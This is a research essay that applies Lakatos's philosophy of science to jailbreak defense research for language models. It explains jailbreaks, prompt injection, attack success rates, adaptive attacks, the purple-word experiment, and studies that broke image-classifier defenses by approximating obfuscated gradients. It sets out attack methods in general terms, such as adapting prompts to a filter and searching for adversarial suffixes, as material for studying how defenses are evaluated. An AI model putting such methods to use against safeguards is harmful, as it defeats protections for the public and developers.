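# Is jailbreak defense research progressive or degenerating?

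## Jailbreaks, defenses and how a defense is tested

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. The developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude train their models to refuse requests for help with things like crimes or weapons, but users have found wordings that get the help anyway ever since ChatGPT came out. Jailbreak defense research is the attempt to stop jailbreaks. It grew out of older work on image classifiers, where from 2013 onward some researchers proposed defenses and others broke them, often with variants of simple, well-known attacks. Much the same has happened with language models.

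Researchers disagree about whether this activity is progress. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed criteria for such disputes that separate research that predicts new facts from research that only patches its failures. Applying them to jailbreak defenses requires some idea of what a defense is and, above all, what people mean when they report that one works.

### How a model learns to refuse

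A developer first trains a language model to predict text in a very large and varied collection, then trains it to follow instructions. The model learns to refuse in a further round of training, in which people or other AI systems judge its replies and the developer adjusts it to make acceptable replies more likely. This learned tendency to refuse is strong on inputs that resemble the training examples but is not guaranteed on other inputs.

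In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) tested defenses by forbidding the word "purple" instead of dangerous content. They generated 3,552 questions that invite the word and used most of them to train three small open models to avoid it. Asked what red and blue make, one trained model replied that the result is "a color that is intermediate between the two". None of the three models used the word on the test questions. An automated search then found strings of characters that, when added to a question, made the models use it almost every time. The models could still produce the word, and their training had covered only ordinary questions.

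Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, offered two explanations for failures of this sort. The first is competing objectives. A model learns to be helpful, to continue text plausibly and to be safe, and an attacker can write a request that sets these aims against each other. To test this, they added instructions about the form of the reply that made a refusal awkward to write, and GPT-4 gave restricted answers. When they reversed the instructions, it gave no restricted answers to any prompt in the set. The second explanation is mismatched generalization. A model learns its abilities from far broader text than the material used to teach it to refuse, so it can read some formats and encodings in which it has never learned to refuse. Both ideas are still in use. For example, *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) takes mismatched generalization as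 its hypothesis and tests it by combining attacks that a model resists individually.

### Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injections

The image-classifier work concerned adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. Goodfellow and Papernot, in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, repeat the standard illustration, in which a small calculated change to a photograph of a panda makes a classifier label it a gibbon with high confidence. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that researchers could cap the change at 8/255 of the brightness range for each pixel and then simply count wrong labels. Jailbreaks have no such cap, since any text might work, and deciding whether a reply is harmful takes judgment. An adversarial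 example can also be a jailbreak. Zimmerman (2026), in *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards*, reports that a team jailbroke small models that accept pictures. The team did this by changing pixels too slightly for a person to notice.

A universal jailbreak is one technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons. It worries developers more than a single successful prompt because a dangerous project involves many questions. Definitions of "most" vary. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper from Anthropic, define it as the "vast majority" of queries in a domain, and in their main test they looked for a technique that could get answers to all ten questions in a set. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research group FAR.AI, set the bar at more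 than 75% success in at least one of five domains. A technique that got answers to eight of ten questions in one domain would therefore be universal by FAR.AI's rule but fall short in Anthropic's test.

In a different attack, prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads to make the model act against its user. People often confuse this with jailbreaking, and the software developer Simon Willison (2024) wrote a post to complain about it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two by who attacks and who is harmed. In a jailbreak, the user attacks by working against the developer's intentions, and the harm usually falls on the public. In a prompt injection, a third party plants text in, for example, an email or a web page, and the user is the victim, whose private data may leak or whose files may disappear. This also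 makes prompt injections hard to recognize by content, since deleting a file is fine when the user wants it deleted.

Any claim about security assumes a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker knows, can do and wants. Wei and colleagues assumed an attacker who types into a chat window and sees only the replies. Kim and colleagues assumed one who has all the model's parameters, which is realistic for a model that anyone can download. An attacker with intermediate access can see the scores the model assigns to its possible outputs. A defense may hold against an attacker who has only the chat window but fail against one who has the parameters, so a success rate is hard to interpret without a threat model.

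### Four places to put a defense

A defender can intervene at four points.

- In the prompt, the defender adds instructions or rewrites the user's text before the model reads it, as *AlcaTRAz* (2026) does with a learned set of character-level changes.
- In the model's training, the developer shows the model examples of attacks and teaches it to refuse them.
- Around the model, the developer places a safety classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks harmful ones.
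- In the design of the surrounding system, the engineer restricts what the model can reach, so that a successful attack does little damage, which is the point of the advice from Willison to "limit the blast radius" of prompt injections.

Developers often combine several of these.

### What an attack success rate measures

The usual score for a defense is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which an attack works. These two shares can differ greatly. Suppose a model complies with a certain harmful request one time in a hundred. An attacker who sends the request once has a 1% chance of success. An attacker who sends the same prompt to the same model 392 times and needs only one success has a chance of 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%.

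The number 392 comes from a published study that compared two attacks and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined that study in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. It had drawn 392 replies per request for the attack that scored 89% and a single reply per request for the other. The Microsoft group then sent plain harmful requests, with no attack, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from 2023. They sent each request fifty times at a high randomness setting and got at least one success on 83% of the requests.

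Someone also has to decide what a success is. Early studies searched replies for stock phrases of refusal. *JailMeter* (2026) compares the criteria in common use and finds them highly inconsistent. Many researchers now give the job to a second language model, the judge, and its errors feed into the result. If the true success rate is α, and the judge recognizes a share *t* of real successes while wrongly flagging a share *f* of failures, the measured rate will average

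*t*α + *f*(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. The choice of requests also matters. One well-known test set listed a request for tips on using adult dating apps as harmful.

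A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of 0%, so that rate needs to be reported alongside a figure for over-refusal, which is when a safeguard blocks harmless requests.

### Static tests and adaptive attacks

A static test runs a defense against a fixed set of attacks that the tester collected beforehand. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the specific defense being tested. Timm and colleagues, who call adaptive attacks "dynamic", count an attack as static even if a language model rewrites it, as long as that model gets no feedback from the target's responses. A static test can be very large. Theirs samples from more than a hundred million variants, made by combining 67 techniques.

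The two kinds of test can give very different results. Suppose a library runs a chatbot that must never give away the ending of a detective novel. Its programmers collect 200 prompts that worked on older chatbots, one for each of 200 novels. Nearly all the prompts are long and theatrical, so the programmers build a filter that blocks prompts of that kind. When they test the chatbot on the same 200 prompts, it gives away two endings, and they report an attack success rate of 1%.

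Then a reader tries the same 200 novels, with up to fifty attempts at each. Her first attempts fail, but she notices that the filter blocks long prompts immediately, while short ones get at least an evasive reply. She switches to short, dull questions and follows up on anything the last reply revealed. With the filter unchanged, she gets 190 of the endings, or 95%.

Retries explain some of that gap. If each saved prompt had an independent 1% chance of working each time it was sent, sending every prompt fifty times would reveal about 40% of the endings. The rest of her success comes from reading the replies and adjusting her approach. Nasr and colleagues measured almost the same two success rates against two published prompt-level defenses against prompt injection. A benchmark's stored attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an automated search that adapted to the defense succeeded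 more than 95% of the time.

The main reason to prefer the adaptive figure is that real attackers can adapt. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) points out that an attacker who revises after each reply learns what a defense blocks and what it lets through, whereas a stored prompt doesn't change. Computer security researchers have long assumed that attackers adapt and that they know the defense's full design. But the result of an adaptive test depends on the attacker's skill. A weak attacker will make a weak defense look strong, and even a skilled attacker's failure doesn't prove the defense sound. Adaptive tests are also expensive (Nasr and colleagues recruited more than 500 people for theirs) and hard to repeat exactly, which partly explains why static tests remain so common.

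### One turn of the cycle

The typical sequence starts when researchers publish a defense and report a low attack success rate. They usually test against the attacks that exist at the time, as *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) observes of the defenses it re-examines. Someone then designs an attack specifically against the new defense, and the success rate rises sharply. The original team or another one proposes a repair, and the sequence repeats.

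Kim and colleagues completed this loop in a single paper with their purple models. After the first attack, they repaired the models with adversarial training, which adds attacks to the training data. They took ten strings their search had found and attached them to half of the training questions. The table shows the share of replies that contained the forbidden word.

| Stage | Llama-IT | Vicuna | Llama-2-chat |
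|---|---|---|---|
| No defense, ordinary questions | 88.4% | 89.1% | 84.9% |
| Defense, ordinary questions | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Defense, strings found by search | 98.9% | 96.5% | 100% |
| Repaired defense, new strings made for the unrepaired model | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Repaired defense, strings made for the repaired model | 91.3% | 100% | 92.3% |

The strings in the fourth row were new to the repaired models, so they were held-out attacks, meaning attacks that played no part in building the defense. They were not adaptive, because the search had produced them against the models before the repair. A paper that ended its tests at that row would have reported a complete success.

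The repair made the defense harder to break. The search needed a string of 20 tokens (word fragments) and 100 steps against the undefended Llama-IT, at least 100 tokens and more than 500 steps against the first defense, and 300 tokens and 2,300 steps against the repaired one. A simple filter that discards any reply containing "purple" would have solved the problem, but only because this test has an exact definition of a bad reply, which nobody has for harmful help.

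According to Rando and colleagues, developers of live products also often respond to a newly reported attack by adding filters or training against it, and often do not announce the change, so outsiders cannot be sure which version they have tested. Because of these defenses, Timm and colleagues expect exact copies of well-known attacks to fail, and write new versions that use the same mechanism.

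### Timeline, 2013 to 2026

The bibliography of Rando and colleagues lists most of the works from before 2025.

- 2013: Biggio and colleagues, evasion attacks on classifiers; Szegedy and colleagues, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*
- 2014: Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, *Explaining and harnessing adversarial examples*
- 2016: Papernot and colleagues, defensive distillation
- 2017: Carlini and Wagner, *Towards evaluating the robustness of neural networks*; Madry and colleagues, adversarial training by robust optimization
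- 2018: Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, *Obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security*
- 2019: Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, randomized smoothing
- 2020: Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry, *On adaptive attacks to adversarial example defenses*
- 2022: Goodside and Willison on prompt injection against GPT-3 (September); OpenAI releases ChatGPT (November)
- 2023: Greshake and colleagues, indirect prompt injection (February); Wei and colleagues, *Jailbroken* (July); Zou and colleagues, automated suffix attacks (July)
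- 2024: Mazeika and colleagues, the HarmBench test set (February); Kim and colleagues, the Purple Problem (March); Zou and colleagues, circuit breakers (June)
- 2025: Sharma and colleagues, *Constitutional Classifiers* (January); a taxonomy from the US standards agency, NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) (March); Nasr and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second* (October)
- 2026: Chouldechova and colleagues on comparing success rates (January); Timm and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard* (July)

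## Lakatos's criteria and how to apply them to a defense

When researchers repeatedly break and repair a defense, the defense may be improving each time or only collecting patches. The philosopher Lakatos asked the same question about scientific theories. He gives his answer mainly in two essays, one from 1970 on falsification and one from 1971 on the history of science, which appear in the posthumous collection *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (Lakatos, 1978).

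Lakatos was arguing with Karl Popper, who held that a scientist should name in advance an observation that would refute a theory, and give the theory up if somebody makes that observation. Lakatos replied that good scientists do not behave like this. Newton's theory of gravitation could not properly explain the moon's motion when he published it. Physicists knew this, but they kept the theory and worked on the problem. By a simple reading of Popper's rule they were wrong, and so is anyone who keeps working on a defense after the first successful attack. Lakatos wanted a rule that would allow some stubbornness of this kind, but not all of it.

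### Hard core, protective belt and plan

Lakatos's unit of appraisal is the research programme, a series of theories that share a hard core and a method for developing them. The hard core is the set of assumptions that the programme's members do not give up when a prediction fails. In Newton's programme, it consisted of the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. To predict where a planet will appear, an astronomer also needs many auxiliary assumptions, such as how many bodies are pulling on it and how far the atmosphere bends its light. These make up the protective belt, and members change them instead of the hard core when a prediction fails.

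Logic permits this. Suppose a core *T* and auxiliary assumptions *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ together imply an observation *O*, and *O* does not occur. Then at least one of *T*, *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ is false, but logic does not determine which, so scientists have to choose which one to blame. Lakatos called the rule of blaming the belt the negative heuristic.

The positive heuristic is a rough plan for improving the belt. Newton first worked out the orbit of one point-like planet around a fixed, point-like sun. He knew this model was wrong, because by his own third law the planet must also pull on the sun. So he let both revolve around their common center of gravity, then added more planets, replaced the points with solid balls, let the balls spin, and finally let the planets pull on one another. Until that last stage he used his plan to decide what to fix next, and according to Lakatos he did not worry much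 about the observations.

Since members can always save the core by changing something else, its survival proves nothing. Lakatos called a change theoretically progressive if the new version keeps the old one's successes and predicts something new, and empirically progressive if some of the new predictions come true. He required every change to predict something new, but he asked for confirmation only now and then. A programme is progressing if it keeps meeting this standard, and degenerating if its members only explain results after the fact.

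### Neptune and Vulcan

Two episodes from Newton's programme show the difference. By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from its calculated path. Urbain Le Verrier in Paris kept Newton's laws, assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where that planet had to be. In September 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. Changing one assumption in the belt, the number of planets, removed the old error and led astronomers to a planet that nobody had recognized before. Lakatos counted the discovery among his favorite examples of a successful prediction.

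In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury. Its perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the sun, was advancing faster than Newton's theory predicted. The modern figure for the excess is 43 arcseconds per century, or a little over a hundredth of a degree. Le Verrier tried the same solution, proposing one or more unseen bodies closer to the sun. Astronomers named the supposed planet Vulcan and searched for it for decades, often during eclipses. Several people reported sightings, but nobody could confirm them. In 1915 Einstein showed that his new theory of gravitation accounts for the 43 arcseconds without an extra planet.

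Before the search, the two repairs were equally good. Each kept the core, removed an error and predicted an object that astronomers could look for. Astronomers never found Vulcan, so that hypothesis was theoretically progressive but never became empirically progressive. They still did not abandon Newton's programme. Mercury's orbit remained one of many unsolved problems, and it came to count as a refutation of Newton only after Einstein had explained it better. Lakatos held that only a better programme can defeat an existing one.

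Lakatos made up a story to show how far a physicist can go to defend a theory. When a planet strays from its predicted path, the physicist proposes that an unseen planet nearby is pulling on it. A new telescope fails to find that planet, so he proposes that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding it. A satellite finds no cloud, so he proposes that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments. Each proposal is respectable because someone can check it, but no check ever confirms one.

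### Three faults in a repair

Lakatos called a repair "ad hoc" if it had any of three faults. He numbered them, but descriptive names are easier to follow.

An *empty* repair predicts nothing new. Saying that Newton's laws hold for every planet except Mercury removes the anomaly but gives astronomers nothing to look for. Redefining a counterexample so that it no longer counts has the same effect.

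An *unconfirmed* repair makes new predictions, but none of them comes true. Vulcan is one example. Lakatos's own example is Lorentz and FitzGerald's proposal that objects shrink slightly in the direction of their motion. They used it to explain why an experiment had failed to detect the earth's movement through the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light.

A *disconnected* repair makes new predictions, some of which come true, but it does not follow from the programme's plan. Lakatos needed this category because otherwise anyone could make a failing theory "progressive" by attaching an unrelated true statement to it. His example is one of Max Planck's early formulas for the radiation of hot bodies, which Planck himself disliked as arbitrary. Lakatos was scathing about fields that rely on such repairs, and named social psychology as one.

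In *String Theory and General Methodology*, Johansson and Matsubara (2009) use a quick test for whether an assumption is ad hoc, which is whether anyone could check it independently of the problem that prompted it. They could not yet decide whether string theory's assumption that exactly six dimensions of space are curled up too small to see passes this test. A repair to a jailbreak defense is much easier to check, since there are always other attacks to try.

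### What makes a prediction novel

These criteria depend on what counts as a novel prediction. Lakatos at first meant new in time. A prediction was novel if it went against what people expected, and the best predictions were of facts that people might never have observed without the theory. Examples include the return of Halley's comet and the existence of Neptune.

Under this rule, Einstein's theory got no credit for explaining Mercury's orbit, because astronomers had known about the unexplained shift in its perihelion for more than fifty years. Yet many physicists thought this explanation was some of the best evidence for the theory. Elie Zahar, who worked with Lakatos, therefore proposed that a fact is novel for a theory if it was not part of the problem the theorist set out to solve. In a later version by John Worrall, who co-edited Lakatos's papers, a fact of any age can support a theory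 if the theorist did not use it to build the theory.

How we define a novel fact can change the verdict on a programme. Copernicus published his system in 1543. If only facts unknown at that time count as novel, his programme had no confirmed novel prediction until 1616, when, according to Lakatos and Zahar, the phases of Venus were confirmed. On Zahar's definition, it had several from the start. For example, planets sometimes seem to stop and move backward, which follows directly if the earth is a moving planet. Earlier astronomers had adjusted their models to reproduce this motion.

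John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes thought that the order of theory and evidence could not matter, because a fact fits a theory equally well whenever it is discovered. This is a good objection to novelty in time but a much weaker one to novelty in use, as another attempt to explain Mercury's orbit shows. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall noticed that he could account for the excess advance of Mercury's perihelion by changing the exponent in Newton's law of gravitation from 2 to 2.00000016. Hall chose that exponent to match the observed excess, whereas Einstein's equations had no such number to adjust. If the excess had been 20 arcseconds or 60, a slightly different exponent would have matched it just as well. Hall would have got agreement whether or not his idea was right, so the agreement is no evidence for it.

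A developer who trains a model on an attack until the attack fails is in Hall's position. The model would pass a test on that attack even if it had learned only to recognize that one attack. Training doesn't guarantee that a held-out attack will fail, so its failure is some evidence for the idea behind the defense. Suppose a held-out attack has a 70% chance of failing if the idea is right and a 10% chance if it is wrong. Its failure then multiplies the odds in favor of the idea by seven. An attack the developer trained on has close to a 100% chance of failing whether or not the idea is right, so its failure barely changes the odds.

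Held-out attacks are therefore novel in Worrall's sense, even if they are older than the defense. An attack from 2023 can be a fair test of a defense from 2026 if the developers never used it. A more recent attack may be a poor test if it only lightly rewords something in the training data.

Use can be hard to detect, though. Suppose developers build five versions of a defense, try them all on one "held-out" attack and publish the version that did best. The attack is no longer held out, even though they trained none of the versions on it, because they used it to choose among them. Knowing about an attack is different from using it. Lakatos wrote that Mercury played no role in Einstein's original design, yet Einstein had written in 1907 that he hoped to explain its orbit. That hope counts against him on a strict reading of Zahar's rule, but not on Worrall's, because Einstein set no quantity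 in the theory to match Mercury. Similarly, an attack that a developer had read about and hoped to stop remains a fair test as long as she did not use it to set or choose anything in the defense.

### How long to wait

Lakatos never said how long a programme may go without success before its members should abandon it. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend thought this left the standard empty, because a programme that seems to be degenerating may be about to recover. A researcher who has waited ten years can always ask, as Feyerabend did, "why not wait a bit longer?" (quoted in Branahl 2024, *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*).

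The objection has some historical support. In 1815 the chemist William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine, at about 35.5, was an obvious exception. Jean Stas gave up on the idea in 1860 after years of careful measurement. In the twentieth century researchers found that ordinary chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, each with a weight close to a whole number. Any time limit short enough to be useful would have ended Prout's programme too early.

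Lakatos answered that Feyerabend had confused judging a programme with telling people what to do. A scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, just as someone may rationally take a risky bet, but must not "deny its poor public record." The scores of the rival programmes must be on display at all times, so that anyone who takes the risk knows what it is.

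This seems right as advice to individual researchers, but it works less well for institutions. Lakatos went on to say that journals should refuse to publish people who cling to a degenerating programme and that foundations should refuse to fund them. Editors and funders still have to decide when to refuse. Lakatos's criteria give them a record to examine but don't set a limit on how much failure to accept. He admitted in a footnote that such decisions can be controversial and need common sense.

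For jailbreak defenses, a public score would list what each defense claimed to stop, who attacked it, how much effort they spent, and how well each repair worked against attacks other than the one that prompted it. Developers leave gaps in that record when they change a live product without announcing it.

Branahl proposes a further verdict for programmes that are neither progressing nor degenerating. He calls a programme stagnant if circumstances outside its members' control prevent the tests that would settle whether it succeeds or fails. (Lakatos once used "stagnating" to mean degenerating.) Branahl's main examples come from fundamental physics, where theorists can be very productive while experiments are out of reach. He does not excuse a field that has plenty of results but no theory to explain them, since there the fault lies with the theory.

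By that rule, stagnation is not an excuse for most jailbreak defense research. Anyone with a modest computer can download a small open model and attack it the same day, and the field has many results. The excuse is more plausible for defenses of commercial systems. Outsiders may lack the access they need to test these properly, so a claim can go unjudged for reasons unrelated to its merits.

### What the criteria ask of a defense

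Lakatos took most of his examples from physics, astronomy and chemistry, but others have applied his method well beyond those fields. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) counts 33 papers that cited him in the first 25 days of 2015, of which at most ten were straight philosophy. One application close to the subject of this report is *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2022), which considers whether artificial neural networks are useful models of the brain. One objection is that the networks must be wrong because adversarial examples fool them but not people. Doerig and colleagues reply that adversarial examples are better seen as "signposts" to a mechanism that human vision has and current networks lack.

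They put the use of neural networks in the hard core and choices such as the training data and the learning rule in the belt, and they judge the programme to be highly progressive. They work in the field they are judging, so their verdict calls for some caution. By Lakatos's standard, a failure counts as a signpost only if somebody follows it and finds something, but it is easy to call a failure a signpost before that happens.

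A claim that a defense works has the form of a prediction. Calling a model robust means predicting that most untried attacks within the threat model will fail. A successful attack is a failed prediction, but under Lakatos's criteria one failed prediction is not enough to condemn a research program. The judgment depends on what the developers change next and which other attacks that change stops. Some critics doubt that these criteria, which were designed for theories of nature, suit a contest in which the opponent can study the defense first.

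In the library chatbot example, the reader with the short, dull questions has now got 190 of the 200 endings, and two programmers propose repairs. The first collects the reader's questions and trains the filter to block anything similar. The second has another model compare each draft reply with a summary of the novel's ending and hold back any reply that reveals it. Another reader has been getting endings through a guessing game that neither programmer has heard of. The library tries both attacks on all 200 novels.

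| Version of the chatbot | Endings lost to short questions | Endings lost to the guessing game (held out) |
|---|---|---|
| Before either repair | 190 (95%) | 160 (80%) |
| Filter for similar questions | 4 (2%) | 158 (79%) |
| Check on replies | 6 (3%) | 50 (25%) |

The filter does slightly better on the attack that prompted the repairs. It has no detectable effect on the held-out attack, since a rate near 80% measured on 200 novels can easily move three points by chance. The check on replies lowers that attack's success rate by 55 points. It works because most ways of getting an ending out of the chatbot require the chatbot to state it, a reason the second programmer could have given in advance.

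Whether the filter is empty or unconfirmed depends on what the first programmer said it would do. If he said only that it would block questions like the first reader's, he made no new prediction, and the filter is empty. If he said it would protect the endings in general, he made a new prediction that failed, and the filter is unconfirmed. The software is the same either way, so before anyone tests a repair, developers need to write down what it should stop. Otherwise, they can choose the more flattering description afterward.

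The starting rate matters as much as the final one. If the guessing game had worked on only 5% of novels before the repairs, the library would learn very little from a rate of 4% afterward.

The held-out attack should also differ in kind from the attack that prompted the repair. Lakatos remarked that someone who has seen one white swan makes no progress by predicting another, because a novel fact has to be improbable given what people already know. By this standard, blocking new strings was only a small success for Kim and colleagues' repaired "purple" models, because the strings were of the same kind as those in the training data.

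Lakatos also required a new version to keep the successes of the old one. The library should check that its chatbot still blocks the long, theatrical prompts it used to block and still talks about detective novels.

A defense can be progressive in this sense and still be insecure. If the second reader adapts her guessing game to the check on replies and gets 150 endings, the library's chatbot still leaks, and the library should not tell publishers otherwise. The check was still a progressive step, because it stopped something its designer had not built it to stop. Lakatos thought experiments could settle the comparison between one version and the next fairly routinely. A verdict on a whole programme needs a long run of such comparisons.

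### Which programme to judge

Jailbreak defense researchers share a goal but disagree about how to reach it. Judging their work in Lakatos's terms requires identifying a hard core. Researchers do not usually write in these terms, so any list of hard cores is a reconstruction. Lakatos accepted such reconstructions in his own work, noting that Prout never spelled out the programme that bears his name. Jailbreak defense has at least three candidate hard cores.

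**Robust training.** The core assumption is that a model can learn to refuse harmful requests in any form it can understand. The plan is to find inputs that beat the current model, train it on them and search again. When an attack succeeds, researchers blame the protective belt, saying that the training covered too few kinds of attack or that the search for them was too weak. A novel success would be a model that resists a kind of attack absent from its training. The programme would be degenerating if every new kind of attack needed its own round of training.

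**Screening by classifier.** The core assumption is that harmful requests and replies have recognizable features, which a separate, dedicated model can learn to detect even when an attacker has fooled the main model. The belt includes the classifier's training examples, the text it reads and the score at which it blocks. A developer can change all of these after a successful attack and leave the core intact. The plan is to describe the forbidden material and produce examples of it in many forms, so catching a disguise that was not in those examples would count as a success. The core would be in doubt if harmful exchanges often looked just like harmless ones, because the classifier could then catch more of them only by blocking more ordinary users.

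**Limiting what a fooled model can do.** The core assumption of this programme is that someone will always find an input that fools the model, so researchers look for safety in the surrounding system. The belt consists of rules about which files, tools and messages the model may touch and when it must ask a person. Since the core assumption leads researchers to expect successful attacks on the model, an anomaly would be real damage that the rules should have prevented. This approach suits prompt injection better than jailbreaks. An engineer can stop a fooled assistant from deleting files, but has far fewer ways to limit the damage when the harm lies in the text of a reply.

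The same result can count differently for different programmes. A new jailbreak of a carefully trained model is an anomaly for robust training, while people who prefer to limit what the model can affect will say they expected it. They are right, but they deserve little credit. Lakatos said that a falling stone is no success for Newton's theory, however often someone drops it, and a new jailbreak is now about as predictable. To earn credit, they have to predict which attacks will do no damage in a system they have restricted, and then let people try those attacks.

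The core of defenses that work in the prompt is harder to name. Some may belong with robust training, since they rely on the model to refuse once the defense has put the request in a better form. Others look more like what Lakatos called immature science, a patchwork of trial and error with no plan for what to try next. Such a patchwork can still contain useful tools, as can the stacks of safeguards that developers put around their products. A filter that stops one more family of attacks is worth having even if it is unrelated to the other layers.

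Each programme may therefore deserve its own verdict. Robust training could be degenerating while classifier screening progresses, or the reverse. One degenerating programme would not show that the whole field is degenerating. Lakatos thought science normally advances when a progressive programme replaces a degenerating one, so a field can advance because its members leave a failing approach for a better one.

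## The case that the field is degenerating

Most of the researchers who doubt that defenses are improving have broken many of them. They don't usually cite Lakatos, but their argument fits his criteria well. A broken defense is a failed prediction, which by his standard proves little on its own. It is more serious that new defenses, built on different ideas, keep failing for the same reason as earlier ones, because this suggests that researchers learned nothing from one failure that helped them prevent the next.

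The main evidence is four studies from 2017 to 2025. In each, researchers took a batch of recent defenses and tried to break all of them. Nicholas Carlini, who now works at Anthropic, co-wrote all four, so the evidence depends heavily on one researcher and his collaborators. That matters less than it would in some fields, because others can rerun a successful attack to check whether it works.

### Ten detectors, 2017

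By 2017 researchers had largely failed to make image classifiers label adversarial examples correctly. Several teams turned to detecting the altered images and rejecting them, which looked easier. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten of these detectors from seven papers on two standard sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (color photographs of things like trucks and airplanes).

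Carlini and Wagner began with an attacker who does not know a detector exists and uses a stronger general-purpose attack than the designers had tried. Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had reported. One had caught 99% of the images made with simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version of it that they could train caught 81% and rejected 28% of ordinary images. When they assumed an attacker who knows the detector completely, five detectors gave no protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple pictures.

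One of the detectors relied on a statistical difference between ordinary and adversarial digits. It broke images down into standard patterns, ordered by how much each contributes to the variation among pictures, and adversarial digits used the least important patterns far more. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the edges of the pictures. MNIST centers each digit in a slightly larger frame, so the border pixels of an ordinary digit are almost always exactly zero, and a typical attack changes them a little. The detector was therefore responding to the way MNIST frames its digits, and the difference disappeared on CIFAR-10.

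Detector designers were predicting that adversarial examples have some feature that ordinary images lack. In the digits case, the prediction held only on one dataset and against attackers who were not trying to evade detection. After examining ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner concluded that nobody knew of any such feature.

Carlini and Wagner found one partial exception. This detector runs the classifier many times with different parts switched off at random and rejects an image if the answers vary too much. It still caught 60% of the images altered by their first attack designed for it. They then changed the quantity that the attack minimizes, and 98% of the images got through. On CIFAR-10 the changes had to be about five times as large as before, though people still could not see them. If they had stopped after their first attempt, they would have reported a fairly good defense.

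They ended by advising designers to use the strongest known attacks, test against an attacker who knows the defense, report how many ordinary images the defense rejects, test on more than one image dataset, and publish their code. They thought this advice might seem obvious, but most of the papers they examined followed none of it.

### Obfuscated gradients, 2018

The next batch of designers had tested their defenses against strong attacks, and the defenses appeared to hold. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defense papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They chose papers that claimed security against an attacker with full access to the model but offered no mathematical proof. They found that seven of the nine defenses relied on the same effect, which they named obfuscated gradients,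 and they broke six of those seven completely and the other partly.

To attack an image classifier, a researcher usually runs a search. Let *L*(*x*, *y*) be the loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier is about image *x* when the right label is *y*. The gradient of the loss, written ∇*L*, states for each pixel whether making it brighter would raise or lower the loss. The attack repeats one small step many times:

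*x*ᵢ₊₁ = Proj(*x*ᵢ + *α* · sign(∇*L*(*x*ᵢ, *y*)))

Each step moves every pixel by a small amount *α* in the direction that raises the loss. "Proj" pulls back any pixel that has moved further from its original value than allowed. After enough steps, the classifier usually gives a wrong label.

A defense obfuscates the gradient if it makes this search fail without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues found three ways this happens.

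**Shattered gradients.** One defense, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.65, 0.66 and 0.67 all become 1111110000, so a tiny change to the pixel has no effect on the output and the gradient is zero. But moving a pixel from 0.69 to 0.71 adds another 1, and that change is within the usual limit. The attackers ran the real defense to get the classifier's answer but used a smooth approximation of the encoding to calculate the gradient.

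Another defense resizes each image at random and adds a random border before classifying it, so a gradient calculated for one random choice is a poor guide to the next. Its designers thought an attack covering many random choices would be "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues broke the defense by averaging the gradient over a sample of choices.

**Vanishing and exploding gradients.** A third kind of defense first cleans up the image with a long chain of calculations. The gradient of a chain is a product of many factors, which can easily become too small or too large to use. A hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003. Again, the attackers calculated the gradient using a simple approximation in place of the chain.

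The table gives the classifier's accuracy on attacked images for the cases where Athalye and colleagues report both figures. The images and the permitted changes differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Defense | Accuracy in the designers' tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
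| Image transformations (strongest version) | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and borders | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (cleans the image first) | 46% | 9% |

Some designers' own results showed evidence of the problem. An attacker with full access can do anything an attacker with less access can, so full access should never make an attack weaker. Yet in tests of thermometer encoding with adversarial training, adversarial images made for a different model reduced accuracy to 67%, while a direct attack with full access left it at 80%. This means the direct attack must have been faulty. Athalye and colleagues list several other signs of a faulty attack, such as random guessing that finds adversarial examples where the attack's search does not.

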